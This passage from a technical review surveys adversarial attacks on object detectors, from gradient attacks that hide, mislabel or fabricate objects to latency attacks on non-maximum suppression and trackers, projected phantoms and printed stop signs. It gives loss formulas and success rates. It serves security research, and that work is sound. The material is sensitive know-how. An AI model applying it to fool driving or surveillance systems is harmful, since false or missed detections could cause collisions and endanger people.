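The patterns were much less effective on other networks. The one computed on the first ZFNet detector reduced the second ZFNet detector's mAP to 22.15%, but the VGG16 detector trained on the same images still scored 66.01%. Adding patterns together strengthened the attack. R-FCN, a two-stage detector with a 101-layer backbone, scored 78.06% on clean images. Patterns from the two detectors with more training data reduced this to 74.68% and 72.78% separately, and to 67.25% when combined.

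Patterns from an image segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, also transferred. One computed on a VGG16-based segmentation network reduced the mAP of a VGG16-based Faster R-CNN from 68.88% to 56.33%. The pattern from the ZFNet detector caused a smaller drop, so sharing a backbone appears to matter more than sharing a task. But a shared backbone isn't enough by itself, since TOG barely transferred from Faster R-CNN to SSD300, which also uses VGG16.

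### Attacking the proposal network

DAG attacks the class labels in the second stage of the detector. The second stage only sees what the proposal network passes on, so an attacker can also make a person disappear by preventing any good proposal from reaching it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, did this with an attack known as RAP. Its loss has one term for objectness and one for the box:

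L = Σ_j z_j log(s_j) + Σ_j z_j [ (Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)² + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)² ]

Here s_j is the objectness of proposal j, and the four Δ values are the corrections the network predicts for its anchor. The switch z_j is 1 if the proposal has a score above 0.4 and overlaps a real object with an IoU above 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the first term makes the proposals look less like objects. Lowering the second pushes the corrections towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000, so any proposal that survives has a box in the wrong place or of the wrong size.

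With τ at 100,000, the slope of the second term, the box term, is about 200,000 for each correction, while the slope of the first is at most 1 for each raw objectness score. If the attack follows the published formula, the box term probably determines most of each step. Li and colleagues give results only for both terms together, so their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

RAP stops after 210 steps, or earlier if no proposal has z_j = 1 or the image quality falls below 30 decibels, a common lower limit for compressed photographs. At that limit, brightness has typically changed by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

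On 3,000 COCO images, RAP reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with VGG16 from 59.2% to 5.1%. A version with a 152-layer backbone was harder to attack, and its mAP fell from 64.8% to 17.3%. Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' shuffled control. On R-FCN, which Li and colleagues did not use to compute the attack, a combination of five patterns reduced mAP only from 60.1% to 47.0%.

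Most of the same researchers later got much better transfer by attacking the proposal network's internal features instead of its outputs (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021, *TransRPN*). The attack makes the changed image's feature maps as different as possible from the clean image's. A pattern computed on a proposal network with VGG16 cut a 152-layer Faster R-CNN from 63% to 4%, and an SSD with a 50-layer backbone from 42% to 16%. RAP's VGG16 pattern had left the 152-layer Faster R-CNN at 55.5%. The comparison is uneven because the newer attack had a budget of 15, about twice that of most attacks on detectors, and was tested on different images.

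### Attacking objectness directly

DAG and RAP depend on a proposal network, so neither works on one-stage detectors. The TOG family of attacks works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors because it uses the detector's own training loss. *LipSSD* (2026) attributes the names "vanishing", "fabrication" and "mislabelling" to TOG.

For a vanishing attack, TOG pretends that the image contains no objects and changes it until the detector agrees:

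new image = Π [ current image − α · sign(gradient of L_obj(current image, ∅)) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty list of objects, so every candidate counts as background. For YOLOv3, the objectness loss from the earlier section then becomes −Σ log(1 − o) over all candidates. The minus sign before α means each step lowers this loss, and changing it to a plus sign turns the vanishing attack into a fabrication attack.

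This loss automatically gives more weight to candidates that the detector rates as more likely to be objects, because its slope with respect to a candidate's raw score equals the candidate's objectness o. A candidate at 0.95 gets 95 times as much weight as one at 0.01, so the attacker doesn't need a list of targets or the objects' true positions. In RAP's objectness term, the slope is 1 − s, where s is the candidate's objectness, so a candidate at 0.95 gets a weight of only 0.05, while one at 0.5 gets 0.5.

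Chow and colleagues used TOG's vanishing attack to reduce Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC from 67.37% to 0.14%. The attack left two versions of SSD with slightly higher mAPs of 5.54% and 6.23%. The same attack was much weaker when Winter and colleagues repeated it on YOLOv3, so these results depend on the exact software as well as the detector's design.

Chow and colleagues also compared TOG's untargeted attack with DAG and RAP on the same Faster R-CNN. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to estimate how noticeable each attack's changes are.

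| Attack | mAP after attack (%) | Seconds per image | Largest change (0 to 255) | Share of pixels changed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 49% | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 53% | 0.994 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | 98% | 0.862 |

TOG is faster because it takes only ten steps, while DAG and RAP needed more than 30. But it changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount, and its images score much lower on similarity to the originals. RAP's largest change to a pixel is more than twice as big as TOG's, yet RAP changes the image much less overall.

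DAG and RAP were also more sensitive to resizing than TOG. Chow and colleagues computed the attacks for images of 600 by 600 pixels and then enlarged them to 700 by 700. mAP recovered from 4.78% to 53.21% with RAP and rose to 30.96% with DAG, but was only 6.84% with TOG. Shrinking the images to 300 by 300 removed enough fine detail to weaken all three attacks, and even TOG left mAP at 50.15%. An attacker who doesn't know how a system resizes its images may therefore get much worse results than these tests suggest.

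### Keeping the box but changing the name

Vanishing and mislabelling attacks aim for different outputs, so they follow the gradients of different losses. For vanishing, the desired output is an empty list, and TOG uses only the objectness loss. For mislabelling, TOG uses a false list, O*, with the boxes that the detector found on the clean image and the labels that the attacker wants:

new image = Π [ current image − α · sign(gradient of L(current image, O*)) ]

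This formula uses the full loss, which has terms for objectness, box position and class. Suppose YOLOv3 predicts a candidate box around a dog with an objectness of 0.9, a "dog" probability of 0.8 and a "cat" probability of 0.05. The vanishing loss is −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, and the class probabilities don't affect it.

If the attacker wants the label "cat", the objectness part of the loss is only −log(0.9) = 0.11, because the target still includes an object. The class part is −log(0.05) − log(1 − 0.8) = 3.00 + 1.61 = 4.61, ignoring the other classes. The attack can therefore reduce the loss mainly by changing the class. Lowering the objectness or moving the box would raise the loss, so the objectness and box terms now help keep the detection in place.

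An attack that makes the detector label a dog as a cat might leave the objectness at 0.9 and raise the "cat" score to 0.9, for a confidence of 0.81. If the attack lowers "dog" to 0.05 but raises "cat" only to 0.3, the confidence is 0.27 and the detector reports nothing at a threshold of 0.5. The attacker must therefore raise one class as well as lower another to change the label, and the object vanishes if the attack lowers the original class without raising another enough.

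To check that the two attacks have different effects, Chow and colleagues counted detections. The vanishing attack sharply reduced the number of detections at every confidence threshold tested, while the mislabelling attack left it almost unchanged. They also tried to give each object the class that the detector had considered least likely. This worked for fewer than 80% of objects, but nearly all objects kept a well-placed box with some wrong label.

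DAG is closer to mislabelling, but it has no term to preserve objectness or box position, so its effect on each object is less predictable. Chow and colleagues class it as an untargeted attack.

### Image-wide attacks since 2025

Detectors of the DETR family have neither a proposal network nor a separate objectness score, so an attacker has to raise the probability of "no object" instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *NumbOD*, which they presented in 2025, use this approach in an attack that needs only a detector's final output. For the boxes that fit each real object best, the class part of their loss is

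L_cls = average of log(p_true) − average of log(p_background).

If a box has a probability of 0.8 for "person" and 0.1 for background, the loss is −0.22 + 2.30 = 2.08. After the attack changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss is −3.00 + 0.11 = −2.89.

NumbOD also pulls both corners of each box towards the top-left corner of the image, so a box that keeps its label shrinks and moves off the object. A third part of the loss splits the image into coarse shapes and fine detail and favours changes to the detail. Zhou and colleagues reason that networks rely heavily on texture and that people are less likely to notice changes to fine detail.

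They ran 50 rounds with a budget of 8 against nine detectors. These are five of the results on COCO, measured as AP50 in percent:

| Detector | Clean | NumbOD |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50.98 | 0.38 |
| YOLOv5 | 53.32 | 0.59 |
| Deformable DETR | 60.79 | 1.69 |
| Sparse R-CNN (learned boxes, no proposal network) | 47.58 | 3.62 |
| VFNet (one-stage) | 51.31 | 5.49 |

Removing anchors and proposal networks did not protect these detectors from an attacker who knows their weights. Another attack from 2025, AFOG, learns which image regions are most vulnerable. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) lists it among the attacks that work on both transformer and convolutional detectors.

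Zhou and colleagues also ran older attacks on their Faster R-CNN. The one-step gradient-sign method reduced AP50 on COCO to 17.81%. PGD reduced it much further, to 3.96%, because it recomputes the gradient after each step. DAG reduced it to 3.36%, TOG to 8.90% and RAP to 11.30%. NumbOD may have beaten TOG partly because TOG normally takes only ten steps.

Results for older attacks can also differ widely between research groups. On VOC, Faster R-CNN's mAP under the RAP attack was 4.78% in tests by Chow and colleagues but 47.46% in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The two groups used different backbones, which could explain some of the gap.

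A budget smaller than 8 may be enough. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) reports that several attacks with different aims brought AP on PASCAL VOC close to zero at a budget of 4, and lowered it substantially even at 2 or less. Unoptimized disturbances did not lower AP at those strengths. At budgets above 4, the vanishing attack increasingly raised the detector's confidence that the objects were background.

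Speed still limits attacks on live video. In Chow and colleagues' tests on a graphics card from 2019, TOG took about 1.7 seconds per image, twelve times as long as Faster R-CNN took to process it. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance. TOG has a universal version for vanishing attacks, and *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) proposes a single pattern that hides objects in every frame of a video.

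## How can a detector be made to see things that are not there?

Adding a false pedestrian should be easier than hiding a real one, because the attacker only has to raise the score of one candidate box, anywhere in the image. In an image with seven objects, YOLOv3 scores about 10,640 candidates that should all count as background. If an attack pushes 1% of them over the confidence threshold, about 106 false boxes enter NMS.

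Each candidate's score also has to rise only a limited amount to count as a detection. If we treat confidence as a single score, a confidence of 0.02 corresponds to a raw score of −3.9. The candidate needs a raw score of 0 to reach a threshold of 0.5, but only −1.1 to reach 0.25, the default in YOLOv5. A low threshold helps a detector find faint or distant objects, but it also makes false detections easier to create.

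NMS partly limits the damage. Neighbouring candidates share most of their pixels, so an attack that raises one candidate's score tends to raise the others' too, and NMS then deletes most of them as duplicates. TOG's fabrication attack raises objectness across the whole image but does nothing to prevent these deletions.

### Daedalus

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, attacked NMS itself. Their attack raises the confidence of the candidates and shrinks their boxes until they overlap too little for NMS to delete them. The loss, which the attack lowers, is

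L = average of [ (confidence − 1)² + ( w · h / (W · H) )² ]

Here w and h are the width and height of a candidate box, W and H are those of the image, and the average covers all candidates of the classes under attack. For a 100 by 100 pixel box with a confidence of 0.2 in a 416 by 416 image, the size term is 0.003 and the confidence term is 0.64. The attack therefore mostly raises confidence at first, and the size of such a box starts to matter once its confidence is close to 1.

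Suppose YOLOv3 puts four boxes of 100 by 100 pixels on one dog, with their centres 10 pixels apart in a row, and NMS has an IoU limit of 0.5. The attack shrinks the boxes to 8 by 8 pixels without moving their centres.

| Box | Centre (x) | Confidence before | IoU with A before | NMS before | Confidence after | IoU with A after | NMS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.95 | – | keeps | 0.99 | – | keeps |
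| B | 210 | 0.90 | 0.82 | deletes | 0.98 | 0 | keeps |
| C | 220 | 0.85 | 0.67 | deletes | 0.98 | 0 | keeps |
| D | 230 | 0.80 | 0.54 | deletes | 0.97 | 0 | keeps |

The small boxes B, C and D do not overlap each other either, so all four survive. They would survive even at 30 by 30 pixels, because boxes of that size with centres 10 pixels apart have an IoU of exactly 0.5. An 8 by 8 box inside the dog's 100 by 100 pixel box has an IoU of 0.006 with it, so an evaluator counts four false detections and also counts the dog as missed.

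Wang and colleagues also tried two more direct losses. One lowered the IoU of every pair of boxes, and the other shrank the boxes while pushing their centres apart. The 10,647 candidates form about 57 million pairs, so both losses were slower, taking 2,376 and 1,549 seconds per image respectively, compared with 1,337 for the simple loss. They were also less reliable. When the loss had to fall by 70%, the IoU loss succeeded on two of ten test images, the distance loss on four and the simple loss on seven. Even the simple loss takes 22 minutes per image, which is far too slow for live video.

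YOLOv3 produced 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469 on versions attacked with Daedalus, or about 2,865 per image. At least 90% of the boxes were false in the weakest attacks, and up to 99.9% in the strongest. mAP, which was between 45% and 59% before the attacks, fell to at most 17.8%, and to zero in all but the weakest attacks. The false boxes lower AP so much because Daedalus pushes their confidence towards 1, which ranks them near the top of the list of detections.

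The average distortion was 19 times greater when Wang and colleagues required the loss to fall by 70% than when they required a 30% fall. They call the changes imperceptible, but that may be true only of the weaker attacks.

Adjusting NMS did not help much, because boxes that do not touch survive at any IoU limit. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, also failed because it too relies on overlap. Wang and colleagues then discarded all boxes below a minimum size, which barely changed the share of false boxes. However, that share can stay high even if the filter removes most of the false boxes, so the test does not show how many were left.

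The attack transfers poorly between detectors with different backbones, so Wang and colleagues computed some examples using YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together. They also counted the models in 1,696 object detection projects on GitHub, and these three accounted for 55%. Many projects load the same published weights, so an attacker may know a system's weights without having access to the system. The combined examples fooled all three detectors, but these were the same three used to compute them. Wang and colleagues also show only individual images, not a success rate.

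### Slowing the detector down

In the example with four boxes, NMS originally made three comparisons. Box A overlapped B, C and D, so NMS deleted them and stopped. After the attack it had to compare A with three boxes, B with two and C with one, for a total of six. If n boxes enter NMS and none overlap, the number of comparisons is

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can require comparing every pair of boxes, which means 44,850 comparisons for 300 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. The network does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, so an attacker can most easily increase the running time by increasing the number of boxes that enter NMS. Attacks that slow a detector in this way are called latency attacks.

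Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a universal perturbation that slows YOLO detectors. Its loss has three parts. The first raises the confidence of candidates below the threshold until they reach it. The second shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus. The third keeps the detector's original boxes in place, so that an operator is less likely to notice the attack. Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case time complexity of NMS as factorial, but the sum above grows only with the square of n. For ten boxes, the sum is 45, whereas ten factorial is 3,628,800.

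Slowing the detector more makes the attack easier to notice, because the detector misses more real objects. On driving images from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, about 80 candidates normally entered non-maximum suppression, which took 2.2 milliseconds. A pattern that kept 77% of the original detections raised this to 9,000 candidates and 13 milliseconds, and increased total processing time by 45%. A stronger pattern, optimized without a term to protect real objects, reached 19,200 candidates and 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. The best-known result, a drop from about 40 to 16 frames per second on video, comes from the stronger pattern.

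The attack works better on driving images than on general photographs because cars and pedestrians usually appear near the middle of driving images, leaving the sides free for false objects. On PASCAL VOC, where objects can be anywhere, the gentler settings added only about 3,000 candidates.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, questioned whether shrinking the boxes was worthwhile. On a GPU, common versions of NMS compute the IoU of every pair whether or not the boxes survive. With n boxes going in and m coming out, they model the running time as

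time ≈ s · (n² + m · n)

where s depends on the hardware. If nearly all boxes are deleted, this is about s · n², and if all survive it is 2s · n². Keeping more boxes alive can therefore at most double the time, while doubling the number that enter quadruples it.

To test this, Chen and colleagues ran NMS on attacked images with different IoU limits. Processing took 200 milliseconds with the limit at 0, when about 550 boxes survived in the median case, and 245 milliseconds with the limit at 1, when all 24,381 survived. Because the number of surviving boxes had little effect on processing time, their attack only raises confidence. It also divides the image into a grid and focuses on cells where it can still add boxes. On one graphics card, it processed 16 images in about three minutes, whereas Daedalus took 145 minutes for ten.

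Both groups measured the small version of YOLOv5. These are average times per image, including the network and NMS:

| Attack | Graphics hardware | Clean (ms) | Attacked (ms) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 | 24.7 | 62.2 | 2.5× |
| Overload | Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10× |
| Overload | 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6× |
| Overload | A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7× |
| Overload | A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4× |

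The Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, was affected the most. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 0.3 metres in 23 milliseconds and 3.2 metres in 230. Overload does not preserve detections of real objects. The detector still found 44% of what it had found on the clean images, but the many false boxes reduced its AP50 to below 0.001.

Both attacks require the target's weights. When Shapira and colleagues tried their strong YOLOv5 pattern on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, it did not slow them, but they found only 10% and 5% of their original objects, respectively. A pattern computed on all three versions together slowed all three.

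In 2025, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit re-tested four attacks on NMS, including these two and Daedalus. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the re-test covered 15 YOLO models and that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes. The universal patterns also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed traffic.

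The re-test also found that newer detectors pass fewer candidates to NMS. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000, which gives 312 million pairs, while YOLOv8 passes only 8,000, which gives 32 million. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that no attack could delay a system by 100 to 500 milliseconds if NMS ran on a GPU. However, they based this on artificial boxes and did not time each attack on each device, and Chen and colleagues' 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX falls within that range. The delay an attacker can cause therefore depends heavily on the device and its settings, and is probably small on a modern system with a fast GPU.

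### Printed and projected objects

The results described so far all come from digital changes to the image. Wang and colleagues also printed Daedalus patterns as posters. To design them, they filmed a room and optimised each poster over many frames, randomly varying its size, angle and position and penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce well. The largest of three posters worked at distances between 0.2 and 1.8 metres, and up to 19.5 degrees to either side. This might be enough to disrupt a camera monitoring a storage cabinet, as they suggested, but not a camera on a moving car.

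Projectors can cover a larger area. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes an attack that projects patterns onto surfaces around a car to create many false objects, and reports ten times the delay of Phantom Sponges under physical conditions. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give the attack's average delay as 2.5 seconds and its collision rate in a simulator as 97%. They also describe DetStorm, another projector attack, which increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Monteuuis and colleagues could not re-test DetStorm because its code was not public.

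An attacker who wants a single false object may only need to show the camera a picture of a stop sign or a pedestrian, with no adversarial pattern. *bAdvertisement* (2022) calls such a picture a phantom, a two-dimensional image of an object that triggers an unwanted reaction from a driver-assistance system. A false stop sign, for example, could make a car brake suddenly and cause a collision.

Researchers have proposed several ways to display phantoms:

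- Nassi and colleagues projected brief images of pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings of a car, as *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes.
- *MobilBye* (2019) targets Mobileye, a widely used commercial driver-assistance unit, with an attack that a drone can carry out.
- The attacker in *bAdvertisement* breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement, so that drivers and the printing staff do not notice it.
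- *GhostImage* (2020) shines a projector at the camera itself. The light reflects inside the lens and forms a faint "ghost" image, and in one demonstration YOLOv3 detected a stop sign that existed only as such a reflection.

Phantoms differ from adversarial examples because the detector often identifies the picture correctly. A projected pedestrian looks like a pedestrian to people too, and the detector's training images do not teach it to exclude flat images of pedestrians. The error arises when the car treats the picture as a solid object. The attacker needs no gradients, weights or surrogate model, so the poor transfer that limits Phantom Sponges and Daedalus is not an obstacle. *Ghost Attack* attributes the weakness to missing depth information. If this is right, training a detector to resist small pixel changes would do little against phantoms, but a sensor that measures distance could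 help.

### Are detectors without NMS immune?

DETR, YOLOv10 and the NMS-free version of YOLO26 do not compare pairs of boxes after the network has run, so an attacker has no such step to slow down. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Overload does not apply directly to these models. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which proposes a defence against latency attacks, found that DETR-family detectors did not slow down as the number of objects grew.

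In a car, the detector's boxes usually go to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker compares every new box with every object it is already following, so its work grows with the number of boxes multiplied by the number of tracked objects. A false box can also start a false track, which the tracker keeps for some time after the box disappears, so later frames are slower too.

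TrackFlood creates false boxes spread across the image, because boxes close together might merge into one track. To count boxes, it replaces the hard confidence threshold of 0.25 with a steep S-shaped curve, as Sharif and colleagues did for Viola-Jones. A candidate with a confidence of 0.05 then counts as 0.00, one with 0.24 as 0.38, one with 0.26 as 0.62 and one with 0.90 as 1.00, and the attack raises the sum of these values.

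Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues computed a universal pattern for each of three detectors, with a budget of 8, and applied the patterns to 593 new frames of driving video. They timed a Jetson AGX Orin, another small computer for vehicles and robots, with the ByteTrack tracker.

| Detector | Boxes per frame | Objects tracked | Tracker time (ms) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.5 → 6.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 | 1.11× |
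| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.3 → 9.1 | 2.26 → 3.60 | 1.24× |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 7.8 → 28.8 | 3.06 → 6.80 | 1.22× |

The detectors' own running time changed by no more than 1%, so removing NMS prevents the delay inside the detector but not the false objects. RT-DETR produced the most false boxes on these crowded scenes, even though it has only 300 queries, compared with 8,400 candidates for the two YOLO models.

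At this budget, the delay is inconvenient but not dangerous. In a separate test of different budgets, every frame with ByteTrack met its 33-millisecond deadline at a budget of 8. At a budget of 32, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long as normal and missed 62% of its deadlines. With a slower tracker, it took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed all of them. A change of 32 per pixel value is four times the usual limit, and people would be much more likely to notice it.

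Attacks on trackers that use the output of detectors with NMS have been far more severe. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that SlowTrack, an earlier attack, raised the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 on the same type of Jetson and increased the tracker's time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks limit their changes to the image in different ways.

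TrackFlood is a white-box attack that changes the digital image, and nobody has shown that it works with a printed or projected pattern. Many of its false boxes were also labelled as chairs, umbrellas or other things that a driving system could ignore. Limiting the number of boxes that reach the tracker prevents most of the delay, but it can also remove real objects. When Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues passed on only ten of RT-DETR's boxes per frame, the time taken fell from 1.08 to 1.01 times normal, but the limit discarded 58% of the detector's boxes on clean images.

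## Do the attacks work on real signs, clothing and vehicles?

An attacker who wants to fool a car or a security camera usually cannot edit its images, so they have to change the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on a road sign or a coat. Changes in distance, angle and light can then spoil the pattern's effect. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could fool a detector at all.

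### The stop-sign dispute

In July of that year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would rarely work from a moving car. They photographed stop signs from a car window and digitally altered 100 of the photographs to fool a YOLO detector. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

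From 0.5 metres, Lu and colleagues' strongest attack cut the detection rate from 65% for unaltered prints to 29%. From 1.5 metres, the detector found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. However, the detector already missed most unaltered signs at that distance, which left little room for an attack to lower the rate. Another set of patterns, coarser than the rest and computed on a road-sign classifier, worked better from farther away. These patterns cut the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

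Evtimov and colleagues then made altered stop signs that fooled road-sign classifiers from many distances and angles. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photographs and videos from Evtimov's group (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as often as real ones.

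Lu and colleagues attributed this to how the classifiers' images were prepared. Evtimov's group had cropped each sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so the sign always filled the frame and distance hardly mattered. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes seldom fit exactly, so the pattern appears at a different position and size within each box. YOLO also uses the area around the sign, which the attacker does not control. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

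Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled a detector themselves, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. In July, they had computed each pattern on a single photograph. This time they computed one pattern on 60 frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They took the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave to any box in each frame and changed the pattern to lower the average of these scores. They also allowed much larger changes than before. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector on one image, but every pattern that worked across many views altered the sign heavily.

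They made three patterns and tested each one twice, first by adding it digitally to video frames and then by printing it and driving past it. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected a stop sign.

| Pattern | Added digitally | Printed | Real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
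| Third (most extreme) | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the third clearly worked in print, and its success depended on the background. With trees behind the signs, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. With sky behind them, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the real one in 80 of 128. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack. The real sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, so the comparison probably understates the pattern's effect.

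### Optimising over random transformations

Lu and colleagues used real video frames to vary the view. Another approach is to simulate the variation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as "expectation over transformation". It looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

average over random t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

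Here x is the original object, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in distance or lighting. P(target | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class after that transformation. The function d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack.

At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of random transformations, applies them to the current pattern and averages the gradients. Computing these gradients requires differentiating through the transformation as well as the model. This is easy for a simple simulated camera, because each pixel in the simulated photograph is a weighted sum of pixels on the object.

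A toy example shows why averaging helps a pattern still work when a camera photographs it. Suppose an attacker can make ten units of change, divided in any way between fine detail and coarse shapes. A stop sign has a raw score of 2.5 from both near and far. From nearby, each unit of fine detail lowers the score by 0.5, and each unit of coarse shape lowers it by 0.3. From far away, the camera blurs the fine detail, so each unit of it lowers the score by only 0.05, while each unit of coarse shape still lowers it by 0.3.

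An attacker who uses only the near view puts all ten units into fine detail. Averaged over both views, fine detail lowers the score by 0.275 per unit and coarse shapes by 0.3, so an attacker who uses both views chooses coarse shapes. The detector's probabilities for "stop sign" are then:

| Pattern | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the near view | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Optimised for both views | 0.38 | 0.38 |

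At a threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the sign at both distances, although it is weaker than the first up close. Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Patterns that work on the street therefore tend to be easy to see, unlike digital changes that alter each pixel value by 8 or less.

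Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the target they had picked at random, in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in only 2%. It labelled an altered baseball "espresso" in 59% of the photographs. The simulated transformations only approximate real light, printers and cameras, but they were close enough for the attack to work on both objects. These results don't show whether the method would also work on a detector, which has to find the object first.

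### Stop signs that detectors miss

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied the method to Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. Their attack averages the classification loss over all region proposals and over random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes. The proposals move when the image changes, which had been a problem for DAG, so ShapeShifter reruns the proposal network at every step. Chen and colleagues left the stop sign's white lettering unchanged so that people could still recognise the sign.

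Chen and colleagues printed one sign for the detector to label as a person, one for it to label as a sports ball, and one to cause any error. Indoors, they photographed each from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). The "person" sign got its intended label in 87% of the photographs, and the "sports ball" sign in 40%. If any error counts as a success, the rates were 93% for each of these two signs and 73% for the third. At 60 degrees to the side, the detector recognised all three as stop signs, and the researchers had not simulated the distortion from such angles. Less conspicuous versions did much worse, with the "person" version succeeding in only 13% of the photographs.

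An attack counted as successful in a photograph if the wrong label had the highest score, even if the detector also reported a stop sign. By this measure, the "person" sign fooled the detector in 14 of the 15 photographs, but the detector still reported a stop sign in two of those 14. A car that brakes for any detected stop sign would have braked in both cases.

Chen and colleagues also drove towards the signs in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting from about 200 feet (60 metres). A real stop sign stood beside each altered one, and the detector found it in every frame. The results for the altered signs were:

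- In 405 frames of the "person" sign, the detector reported a person in 190, a stop sign in one and nothing in 214.
- In 445 frames of the "sports ball" sign, it reported a sports ball in 161, nothing in 284 and never a stop sign.
- In 367 frames of the third sign, it reported a bird in six and nothing in the other 361.

The signs intended to change the label thus more often made the detection disappear, which can happen with any mislabelling attack.

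The signs were much less effective against other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs of each sign through seven other models. Six of the models found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the third sign. The "person" sign fooled some models more often, but four of the seven still found a stop sign in at least 11 of the 15 photographs.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked YOLOv2. Several of them had made the earlier signs that fooled only classifiers. YOLOv2 makes 1,805 predictions, 5 in each of 19 × 19 grid cells, and their attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them. In early tests, their patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation.

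They filmed each sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture. One attack covered the whole sign with a poster, and the other covered only part of it with stickers. These are the shares of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
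| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Eykholt and colleagues computed the attacks on YOLOv2 alone, so the last two rows show how well they transferred to Faster R-CNN. They transferred well indoors but much less well outdoors. These rates are harder to interpret than ShapeShifter's because the researchers give no figures for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. Their Faster R-CNN also reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, so it may have missed some signs even without an attack.

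The stickers also counter an earlier result. When Lu and colleagues changed only part of a stop sign, their attack worked only occasionally, mostly on distant signs. They suggested that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence. This search does make physical attacks harder, but two groups found ways around it within a few months.

### Patches and clothing that hide people

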